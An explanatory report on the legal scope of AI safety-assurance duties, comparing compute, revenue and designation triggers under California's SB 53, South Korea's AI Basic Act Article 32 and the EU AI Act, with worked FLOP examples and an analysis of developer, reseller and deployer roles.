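# Who Should Owe AI Safety-Assurance Duties: Particular Advanced Systems or All Model Providers

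## What a safety-assurance duty is and what it can attach to

A safety-assurance duty is a legal duty to identify, assess and reduce the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system, and to show a regulator or the public that this has been done. Lawmakers and regulators in the European Union, South Korea, China and several US states have written such duties in the past few years. Some apply to individual models, usually based on the amount of computation used to train them. Others apply to companies above a certain size, or to every company that offers a model to the public.

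A company that has trained a model, or adapted someone else's, first has to find out whether it owes a safety-assurance duty, to whom, and from what date.

### Four choices inside one duty

Defining who owes a safety-assurance duty involves four choices, which statutes often combine in a single definition. The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force, such as an amount of training computation, a level of revenue or a regulator's decision. The duty-bearer is the person or company that must perform the duty and faces the penalty for failing. The object is what the duty-bearer must assess, which may be one model or the company's whole practice of managing risk. The fourth choice is who decides whether a company is covered. Either the company checks itself against the rule, or a regulator names it.

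In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) distinguishes what a law regulates (its material scope) from whom it regulates (its personal scope), and sets personal scope aside as a hard question that deserves its own paper.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how the four can differ. A person who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. The trigger for these duties therefore combines a model's training compute with a company's revenue. The duties also have two objects, since the large developer must publish one risk framework for all its frontier models and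 a report for each new model it releases. The developer determines its own status from its own figures. In the European Union, by contrast, the heaviest model duties fall on the provider of each model above 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add a model by its own decision.

A law's scope is model-based when a model's properties determine whether the law applies, and entity-based when the company's properties do. This distinction mostly concerns what triggers the duty. For example, a law can select companies by revenue and then require them to assess each model separately.

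### From the training run to the end user

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI model consists of its parameters, which are the numbers produced by training, and its architecture, which determines how a computer combines them. It defines a system as the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

The laboratory is the developer. It also becomes a provider when it sells access to the model under its own name. Under Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A software company then buys access and builds an assistant for drafting contracts by adding a user interface, standing instructions, a search tool for legal documents and a filter for unwanted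 answers. The assistant is a system, and the software company is its provider. A law firm that gives the assistant to its lawyers is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The lawyer who types a request is the end user.

These labels do not correspond exactly from one law to the next. Under SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer when training begins, even if no sale follows, whereas a provider under European law must put its AI on the market. South Korea's law distinguishes AI developers from "AI-using business operators", and the software house would be an AI-using business operator. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, warns that the Korean categories do not match the European provider and deployer, and explains that an operator who substantially changes the AI also becomes a developer.

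The word "model" has an even looser meaning. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, compared with 43 of AI models. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model". SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very nearly the AI Act's definition of a *system*. In CSET's translation, Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines an "AI system" similarly.

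The confusion may do little harm when one laboratory builds both the model and the product, but it matters when a company builds a product on another developer's model. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the parts they had built around the model had drawn out the behaviour. A duty that covers only the model can miss the effect of an instruction or a missing filter on the model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues also discuss Italy, where the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may well have stayed embedded in the model. A duty that covers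 only the system can leave this kind of problem in place.

### Four kinds of threshold

Most triggers are thresholds, which put whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity under more scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, sorts possible thresholds by what they measure and pairs each with an older example from outside AI.

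| What the threshold measures | Possible use for AI | An older example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Lighter duties for companies with few employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten employees or fewer from keeping injury logs |
| The cost of the model | Duties above a given amount of training computation | US clean-air law requires permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
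| The model itself | Duties for models that score highly on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | US product-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| The model's impact | Duties for models with many commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra scrutiny on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Training computation is in the cost row because it measures what the developer put in and only indirectly what the model can do, though it is also, in a sense, a property of the model. How well it tracks risk is disputed. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter.

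The four quantities also become known at different times. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, because it has to budget for that computation. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. This timing limits which duties each threshold can usefully trigger. For example, a duty to choose training data carefully is of little use if a company learns from its user count two years later that the duty applied.

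A more ambitious trigger is relative capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. This definition moves with the technology, so nobody has to update a numerical threshold. But to know whether the duty applies, a company must know its competitors' results as well as its own, and its status can change even if it does nothing.

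### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's performance, in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

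For large language models of the common "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split text into word fragments called tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Running the model forwards to make a prediction takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition), and running backwards through it to work out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

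Suppose the laboratory's model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far above the European threshold of 10^25, which training passes after a little over 4 trillion tokens, and just below the threshold of 10^26 that California and South Korea use. If the laboratory then trains the model on about 2 trillion more tokens, using about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26. California's SB 53 explicitly adds a developer's later fine-tuning to the original run, so increasing the training compute by about five per cent makes the laboratory a frontier developer.

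Suppose instead that the software house does the extra training. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute. That threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP here, and the software house uses far less. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet its threshold. On the natural reading, neither company qualifies, so the model would be above the threshold but nobody would owe the duties.

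A four per cent margin is in any case smaller than the uncertainty in measuring compute. Companies can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Running 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 50 per cent of peak speed yields roughly the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP of the example. At 55 per cent, the total is nearly 1.06 × 10^26. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, which for this model means a range from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. That tolerance is harmless at the European threshold, because the whole range lies above it, but a regulator who allowed the same tolerance at 10^26 could not tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

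*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for what computation to count, and that most estimates cover only the final run of the main training stage. The Commission says developers should also count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model from which the new one learns. A published figure just under a threshold may therefore omit computation that would put the model over it.

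### Two errors, and the cost of not knowing

Any scope rule can cover cases that do not need regulating, which Schuett calls over-inclusiveness, or leave out cases that do, which he calls under-inclusiveness. A threshold based on company size can do both. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small developer can produce an influential and potentially risky model, which a size threshold would miss. Such a threshold could also cover a very large, established company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

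Moving the threshold trades the error of covering harmless developers against the error of missing dangerous ones. Combining conditions does the same. When a law requires both high compute and high revenue, it covers fewer harmless developers but may miss more of the dangerous ones. California's legislature openly accepted this tradeoff in SB 53, recording that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

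Lawmakers can also reduce both errors with exceptions and judgement, but this makes the rules less certain. For example, the lighter European duties apply to all general-purpose models, which the European Commission identifies with an indicative test. The test combines a training-compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets the test, but the Commission considers it outside the category if it can do nothing else well. A model below the compute threshold can also fall inside the category if it is unusually general. These corrections are sensible, but they mean that a company can't determine whether the duties apply from the test alone.

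This kind of uncertainty causes problems even if the rule, correctly applied, would sort every developer perfectly. A company that owes nothing may still pay for legal advice and paperwork, or stop a training run early to stay clear of a threshold, while a company that owes a great deal may sincerely believe it doesn't. Schuett cites the EU's Court of Justice, which requires that people be able "to know precisely the extent of the obligations" a rule imposes on them, and the US doctrine that a law is invalid if ordinary people must guess at its meaning. He also separates precision from practicability, which means that the people applying a rule can do so with little effort and with information they normally have. For example, a threshold of one million users is precise, but a developer that has released its model for anyone to download may have no way to count them.

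How these burdens fall also depends on who decides which companies are covered. If each company decides whether it is covered, the duty reaches everyone at once, but the regulator depends on the companies' honesty and competence. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to judge whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which a company showed no sign of having complied and outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking the rule or had judged itself outside it. Compute is also hard for outsiders to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for confirming that developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every relevant run. If the regulator names the companies itself, it removes most of the doubt about whether those companies are covered, but a dangerous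 model can go uncovered until the regulator notices it.

California's SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can know whether it meets them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result.

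## South Korea's duty on AI systems above a compute threshold

Article 32 of South Korea's Framework Act on artificial intelligence (the AI Basic Act) places a safety-assurance duty on businesses that supply AI systems whose training compute has reached a set amount. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it has applied in full since 22 January 2026.

Under Article 32, an "AI business operator" must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle of an AI system above the compute threshold. It must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to AI-related safety accidents. The operator then submits the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, whose ministry enforces the Act.

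An Enforcement Decree sets the Act's threshold. A ministerial notice will set binding methods for performing the duty, and a non-binding guideline explains how the ministry interprets the law. The ministry issued the decree and the guideline in the week the Act took effect. It released a draft of the notice in July 2026 but had not adopted it by 29 October, as Park Dong-hae reported in *Regulating Even In-House AI?* (2026). Any operator that met the conditions in January has therefore owed a duty for months without binding rules on how to perform it.

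Articles 33 to 35 set separate duties for "high-impact AI", a category defined by the AI's use, such as screening job applicants, reviewing loans or running nuclear facilities. Article 32 starts with a compute threshold instead, so one system can fall under both. Most debate over who counts as an operator has concerned high-impact AI, but Article 32 uses the same definitions.

### Three conditions that must all hold

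Article 32 itself mentions only computation. In the translation by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, it covers a system whose cumulative training computation reaches "the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree". Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) explains that Article 24 of the decree sets this standard at 10^26 FLOP and adds two qualitative conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

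Summaries of the law differ on whether exceeding the compute threshold is enough for a system to be covered. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), published by the law firm Cooley five days after the Act took effect, defines covered systems only by a compute threshold. In *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), the software trade group BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, states that AI must meet all three conditions, but a page later it treats any AI trained above 10^26 FLOP as covered.

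The decree requires a system to meet all three conditions. Park cites the two qualitative conditions as further items in the same paragraph of the decree, and they apply in addition to the compute figure. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *Frontier AI Comes Inside the Regulatory Framework*, a report for the news site ZDNet Korea, says explicitly that a system must meet all three. The shorter version of the test probably comes from reading Article 32 without the decree.

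A company whose system is clearly below 10^26 FLOP does not need to assess the other conditions. Above that figure, it has to judge whether its technology is state of the art and how widely its system could cause harm, and neither condition has a numerical threshold. A drawback of the first condition, as of any relative trigger, is that a system can stop meeting it as newer ones are released. For example, GPT-4.5 may no longer count as state of the art, because OpenAI has released several newer models since releasing it in February 2025.

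A company can't easily settle these doubts in advance. Article 33 lets an operator ask the minister to confirm whether its product is high-impact AI, but Article 32 has no such procedure. Even under Article 33, operators must first review the question themselves, and the ministry accepts requests only where they still need confirmation, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains in *The Unfamiliar Name "High-Impact AI"* (2026).

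The two extra conditions also narrow the duty more than the Act's wording suggests, since Article 32 seems to let the decree set only an amount of computation. The companies concerned have little reason to object to this. The Korean rule is broader than California's current law in that it applies to AI systems in general, not only to general-purpose models. For example, a specialised scientific system trained with 10^26 FLOP would meet Korea's compute condition. Park traces Article 32 partly to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

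In early 2026, Park found no Korean model and only a few American ones above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and he called the available forecasts speculative. The research group Epoch AI estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that of GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 would fall below the threshold only if Epoch's estimate were almost four times too high. Developers have released more models since then, so the number above the threshold has probably grown. Models above the threshold are only candidates for the duty, because they must also meet the two qualitative conditions.

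### Development operators and use operators

The Act regulates one category of business, the AI business operator, and divides it into two types. A development operator develops and provides AI. A use operator offers AI products or services using AI provided by a development operator. Article 32 places its duty on "an AI business operator" without specifying which type.

Companies complained about this before the Act took effect. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) told the ministry that the draft rules applied the term too broadly and inconsistently. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers, who build and supply systems, from those of deployers, who integrate them into services, and to define "user" as the end user who receives the product.

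In its January 2026 guideline on high-impact AI, the ministry interpreted "use operator" by giving more weight to the word "provides" than to the phrase "by using". On this reading, a use operator supplies an AI product or service to others, whether it built the product or resells it. A company that uses AI in its own work is a "user", and the Act protects users. Many had thought, because of the phrase "by using", that a use operator was roughly what European law calls a deployer.

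Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *We Must Draw Our Company's "AI Map"*, gives the example of a use operator as an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. A firm does not become a use operator merely because its employees summarise internal documents with generative AI.

### One model, four companies

The contract-drafting example can be extended to include a reseller. Company A trains the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it to the public and to other businesses. Company B builds the assistant on it, company C resells the assistant without changing it, and the law firm, D, gives it to its lawyers. In this example, the assistant meets the two qualitative conditions, as A's own service does.

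| Company | Category on the ministry's reading | Article 32 as worded | Ministry's January 2026 guidance | Draft notice of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the model | Development operator | Owes the duty | Owes the duty | Owes the duty |
| B builds the assistant | Use operator, perhaps also development operator | Owes the duty | Depends on B's category | Depends on whether the duty concerns the model or the system |
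| C resells the assistant | Use operator | Owes the duty | No duty | No duty |
| D uses the assistant | User | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Under a literal reading, Article 32 could require three companies to assess largely the same technology and each send their results to the minister. C would have to manage risks throughout the life cycle of a system it may know little about beyond what is in its sales contract. The ministry avoids this by assigning the safety duty only to development operators, as Park shows by comparing the Act with the ministry's rules and guidelines.

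That settles the matter for C as long as the ministry keeps its position, but guidelines do not bind the courts. Park argues that the ministry has misread the Act. He thinks that "by using" is hard to apply to developers and resellers, and that legislators who had modelled the Act on European law more plausibly meant deployers. If a court agreed, C would no longer count as an operator, but D would. Article 32's wording would then cover a law firm that had only bought a subscription.

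B's position is even less certain. Lee's chatbot example suggests that B is a use operator, but in Park's account of the ministry's reading, a company that develops and supplies an AI hiring product is both a development operator and a use operator. B has also developed a product, although someone else trained the model inside it. If B counts as a development operator, assigning the duty to development operators doesn't exclude B.

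Part of the difficulty is that Article 32 regulates systems, but its threshold is based on the compute used to train a model. Training A's model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and B developed a system containing that model. BSA points out that a single language model can be part of hundreds of systems, from translation applications to chatbots, and asks the ministry to state that Article 32 applies to models. That would settle whether B owes the duty, at least where B leaves the model unchanged.

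For high-impact AI, BSA asked for the opposite in December 2025. It argued that those duties should apply to systems, not models, because the same underlying technology can have high-impact and low-impact uses. Taken together, its two requests would apply compute-based duties to models and use-based duties to systems. This division could leave a gap because, as in the AlienChat case, the parts B adds can create risks that A never sees. If the assistant's use is not on the high-impact list, nobody would have to assess those risks.

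### When fine-tuning crosses the line

Suppose, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, that A stops training just under the threshold and B's further training adds about five per cent, taking the total about one per cent over it. Fine-tuning on that scale would not bring B under the European model duties or, on the natural reading, California's. But under the Korean draft notice, an operator that brings an AI system into scope by substantially changing it would take on all the duties in Article 32. A would owe nothing because its own model is below the threshold.

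The draft does not define "substantial change". If any change that takes a system over the threshold is substantial, B owes the whole duty. If the change must also be large in itself, five per cent more training may not qualify, in which case nobody owes the duty.

The counting method adds to the uncertainty. The draft counts all computation related to training, explicitly including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets operators exclude computation that did not contribute substantially to the AI's actual performance. It does not define a substantial contribution either. In this example, B could return to the threshold by excluding only about one per cent of the total, so the treatment of a few unsuccessful training runs could determine whether the total exceeds the threshold.

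BSA objects that B cannot perform the duty properly. Fine-tuning a model doesn't give a company access to its original training data, its architecture, the developer's test results or a record of its known limitations, so the company with the least information would have to document how the AI was developed. BSA therefore wants to limit a modifier's duty to the risks its own changes create. It also asks the ministry not to make the original developer automatically responsible for what others do to the model later.

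The complaint about access is persuasive, but BSA's remedy would leave a gap. If B answers only for its changes and A owes nothing, nobody has to assess the risks already present in the base model, even though the finished system is above the threshold. One solution would be to require A to give B its test results and a description of the model's known limitations. B could then assess the whole system without reconstructing A's work.

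### AI that a company keeps to itself

Both kinds of operator must "provide" something, so it is unclear whether the law covers a company that builds AI only for its own use. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that develops its own AI to review loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore neither a development operator nor a use operator. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them. Kang wanted the law to rule out this argument. Kim Dong-won's *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (2026) makes clear that she did not claim in-house AI is exempt.

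Kang's example concerns high-impact AI, but the same argument would apply under Article 32. A laboratory could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP, use it only for its own research and argue that it had provided nothing to anyone. The duty is supposed to cover the whole life cycle, but it would then exclude safety accidents during training or internal use. California's law does not have this gap, because a person can become a frontier developer by starting to train a frontier model.

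### Who protects whom

Park's main criticism is that the Act and the ministry's guidelines do not sensibly define who has to protect whom. His example is a developer that sells AI for hiring, a start-up that resells it, a company that uses it to recruit and a person who applies for a job there. European law gives the developer and the recruiting company duties that protect the applicant. Under the Korean rules for high-impact AI, the developer and the reseller mainly have to protect the "user", which the ministry interprets as the recruiting company. The applicant is only an "affected person", whom the Act mentions in connection with impact assessments but not in its other protective duties.

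Park considers this backwards, because a recruiting company can protect itself in its contract with the supplier, while an applicant has no such contract. He compares AI with environmental hazards, where the law protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, not just its buyers.

He attributes the outcome to the ministry's history and its decision to reinterpret the Act instead of amending it. The part of the ministry that handles AI policy descends from a telecommunications regulator, which traditionally protected subscribers from carriers. The ministry wanted to spare businesses across the economy that merely use AI, so it reinterpreted the Act to move deployers from the regulated side to the protected side and shifted duties meant for them to developers and resellers. The guidelines also recommend protecting affected persons, though the Act gives no clear basis for this.

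Park is involved in the dispute he describes. He works with the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which has told the ministry to revise the Act, and he chaired the subcommittee that drafted the prototype for that instruction. His claim that the ministry was also seeking to enlarge its own authority is an interpretation of its motives, and is harder to check than his account of the categories, which rests on the published guidelines.

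The criticism applies only partly to Article 32. Park himself writes that the ministry changed little there because so few developers are affected, and that its safety guideline aims to protect the public from the risks of the most advanced systems. The decree's third condition likewise refers to human life, safety and rights, not customers. Article 32 is therefore clearer about whom the duty protects than about who owes it. Park still finds the guideline's obligations broad and ambiguous. He also questions basing the threshold on training alone, now that computation during use matters so much.

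Park's objection to giving developers duties that arise during use is also relevant here. In the guidelines on high-impact AI, the ministry expects developers to monitor systems in operation, collect feedback and train the companies that use them. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download may not know who those companies are. Article 32 also covers the whole life cycle, so A faces a similar problem once B, C and D are using its model. Park would give each task to whichever participant can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That would usually be A for a flaw introduced during training, and may well be D for a badly chosen use of the finished assistant.

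### Reporting accidents

The draft notice of July 2026 sets three deadlines for reporting accidents. An operator must report an accident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It then has seven days to describe its initial response and 15 days to describe the outcome, both counted from the first report. The final report must cover the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of remaining risks and a plan to prevent a recurrence. The ministry can still change these deadlines before it adopts the notice.

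BSA doubts that companies can meet the reporting deadlines. It is unclear whether the 24 hours start when an operator first suspects an accident, has good reason to believe one has happened, or has confirmed it. The draft also does not specify who must report when several companies are involved. In the earlier example, D's lawyers may notice a problem first, but D is not an operator, and the news might pass through C and B before reaching A. BSA proposes that the period start only once the operator has confirmed the accident, and that operators not be liable for failing to report what they could not reasonably have known. It notes that California generally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

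The definition of an accident is also uncertain. The draft covers cases where a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights has materialised, or where AI has caused serious harm to public safety. South Korea's constitution recognises many fundamental rights, including equality, privacy, free expression and property. On a broad reading, an inaccurate answer that damages somebody's reputation could be reportable. BSA would limit the duty to specific serious harms such as death, grave injury or major property damage.

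BSA adds that a broad definition could encourage operators to assess fewer risks, so that fewer events would count as risks that had materialised. This argument is weaker than the narrower complaint that many trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to find. The draft defines risk by the possible harm to people, so an operator that left a danger out of its assessment would still have to report the resulting accident.

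Business groups disagree on when the ministry should adopt the notice. BSA wants it to wait until a study group on reforming the Act has finished, because companies might otherwise build procedures around rules that soon change. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large Korean companies, asked the ministry in October to quickly adopt this notice and another on high-impact AI, because its members do not know what to prepare for. The groups may disagree partly because their members are not equally exposed to the duty. BSA's members include developers of the largest American models, while Park found no Korean model above the threshold.

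### Small fines and a long grace period

The minister can order an operator to correct a breach or suspend the activity concerned. Administrative fines under the Act go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for any company able to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. A suspension order could cost much more, because it might interrupt a service in Korea.

The ministry has suspended fines for a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it will investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee Keun-woo stresses that the duties still apply during this period. An operator that ignores Article 32 is already breaking the law, even though the ministry is unlikely to act on it before late January 2027. Park Jong-jin reported in *AI Basic Act Heads Toward Tidier Terms and Minimal Regulation* (2026) that some in the debate want a longer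 grace period.

The ministry also has to reach companies abroad, since the models that Park identified as likely to pass the threshold are American. Article 36 requires a foreign operator to appoint a representative in South Korea, and report the appointment to the ministry, if it meets any one of four conditions:

- total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million);
- annual revenue from AI of at least 10 billion won (about $6.7 million);
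- an average of at least one million users in South Korea during the last quarter of the previous year;
- an earlier fine under the Act.

The Act uses company size to decide which foreign firms need a local representative, and a compute threshold to decide which systems need a safety assessment. Reports of these appointments give the ministry a list of large foreign AI businesses, but they don't show which of those businesses owe the duty in Article 32. BSA has asked the government to count only revenue from Korean users, and to make clear that the representative is a contact point and not liable for what the operator does. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* recommends that American companies assess compliance before they launch a product in South Korea.

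### Proposals to change the duty

The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy wants to amend the Act itself. It finalised an action plan with 99 tasks in February 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Under item 34, the ministry should make affected persons the protected group, divide duties among developers, distributors and deployers, and define how far a developer's responsibility extends after it supplies its AI. The ministry should also identify who is responsible after somebody materially changes a system. These changes would resolve most of the uncertainty about B, C and D, though Park was unsure how many of the changes the ministry would put into a bill.

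The Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests in October 2026, several of which concern the same boundary. The federation wants duties to follow each company's role, so a firm that turns ordinary office software into a high-impact service would have to manage the risks of the new use. It also wants the law to distinguish in-house AI from services for outside customers, unless the in-house AI is high-impact. Sharing within a corporate group would count as internal use if the companies met security and management requirements. Kang's bank would remain covered, because loan review is a high-impact use. A laboratory that kept a very large model for its own research might not be, so an in-house exemption would need an exception for Article 32.

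A bill of 3 August 2026 would change who decides which models are covered. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members of the National Assembly proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Output Labels* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) reports the sponsors' view that the present Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks an adequate system for high-risk models. The sponsors give little weight to Article 32, which already requires risk management for the largest systems.

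Designation would nevertheless address two weaknesses of Article 32. It would apply to a named model, so it would avoid the confusion between models and systems, and the developer would know that the duty applied. The state could also designate a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. As with any designation scheme, however, officials would have to notice a model first. If designation replaced the compute threshold, developers might wait for a decision before doing anything. It would work better as an addition to the threshold, which would cover developers automatically, while officials could designate models that it misses.

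Ahn counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One of them, from Ahn Cheol-soo, also of the People Power Party, would divide a duty by role, giving each party the task it is best placed to do. Development operators would mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can read, and the companies that build services on the AI would mark it in a form that people can recognise. A revised Article 32 could make a similar division, with the company that trained the model assessing the model and the company that built the service assessing what it had added.

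The ministry's study group has been more cautious. Lee Sang-yong, a professor at Konkuk University, chaired it for about eight months, and it considered more than 1,000 enquiries to the Act's support desk. Park Jong-jin reported on 9 December 2026 that the group's draft would clarify the terms "development operator", "use operator" and "user", and would keep the existing policy of minimum regulation. BSA had expected the group to consider whether compute is still a suitable threshold and whether Article 32 should apply to models or systems. Park mentions no decision on either question. Clearer terms would help C and D, but B's position would stay uncertain until the law specifies whether the duty applies to the model or the system.

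### Whether to publish names and frameworks

Article 32 requires operators to send their results to the minister but does not require the results to be made public. None of the bills Ahn describes would create a public list of the operators covered by Article 32 or require them to publish their risk-management frameworks. Neither measure appears in the Federation of Korean Industries' reported requests or in Park Jong-jin's account of the study group's draft.

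The rules on high-impact AI do require operators to disclose, on their websites or elsewhere, how they have met their obligations. The federation wants to abolish this requirement. It argues that much of the content is core technical information, so companies can publish little of substance. It would instead require developers to give their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection to the companies that build on their AI. Developers currently only have to make an effort to supply such material.

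A stronger duty to pass on information would help B, which needs details that no developer would publish. It would not help the people the system affects, or researchers who want to compare developers' precautions. The government could require a detailed confidential document for business customers and a shorter public one for everyone else. California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so developers that also operate there could reuse much of that work.

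The federation's objection is even weaker against a list of names, which would reveal no technical information. The three-part test makes such a list more valuable in South Korea than it would be under a pure compute threshold, because outsiders can estimate a model's training compute but cannot tell whether its developer considers it state of the art or thinks its possible harms broad enough. If a developer has submitted nothing, the result is the same "null compliance" as under New York's earlier AI rule. A list would also let B and its customers check whether anyone had accepted responsibility for the model they depend on.

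Customers might take a model's absence from a published list as a sign that it is safe, when its developer may have stayed below the threshold or failed to report. Developers might also resist being named if the public took the list to be a register of dangerous products. The ministry could limit both problems by publishing only the names of operators that have submitted results, with the date and the system concerned. This would show which operators had accepted the duty, but not which had wrongly avoided it. To publish a complete list, the ministry would itself have to apply the two qualitative conditions to each candidate system, and Article 32 gives it no procedure for doing so.

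## The European Union's duties for all model providers and for listed models

Unlike South Korea's Article 32, the European Union's AI Act sets out a procedure for settling whether the duty applies to a model and requires the regulator to publish a list of the models concerned. It also places duties on more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

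These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission alone enforces them, through its AI Office, but it could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Documentation for every model, risk management for a few

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act divide the duties like this:

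| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model and how it was developed (Article 53) | All providers, except some open-source ones | The AI Office, on request |
| Explain the model's capabilities and limits (Article 53) | All providers, except some open-source ones | Companies that build systems on the model |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53) | All providers | Nobody in particular |
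| Summarise the content used for training (Article 53) | All providers | The public |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Nobody in particular |
| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Nobody in particular |

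Article 53 mostly requires providers to supply information that other companies need in order to build on the model and that copyright holders need in order to see what went into it. It does not require a provider to find out whether its model is dangerous; that safety-assurance duty is in Article 55.

Both articles apply only to providers. In the example of the contract-drafting assistant, company A, which trained the model, owes these duties, while the reseller C and the law firm D do not. The European Commission describes a case much like D's, in which an employer buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market. The employer is not the model's provider and need not check that the provider complies. Company B, which built the assistant, has separate duties as the provider of a system. It becomes the provider of a model only if it heavily modifies A's model.

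### Entering the second tier

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Like South Korea's "state-of-the-art" condition, this test alone would leave a company uncertain whether its model is covered, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

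Read literally, the test also covers a very capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has removed most of the doubt about whether providers of such models have to act, by stating that it does not expect them to notify it or perform the Article 55 duties unless it has designated their model. That statement does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over how the Act is interpreted. But only the Commission can enforce these duties, so a provider that relies on its statement takes little risk.

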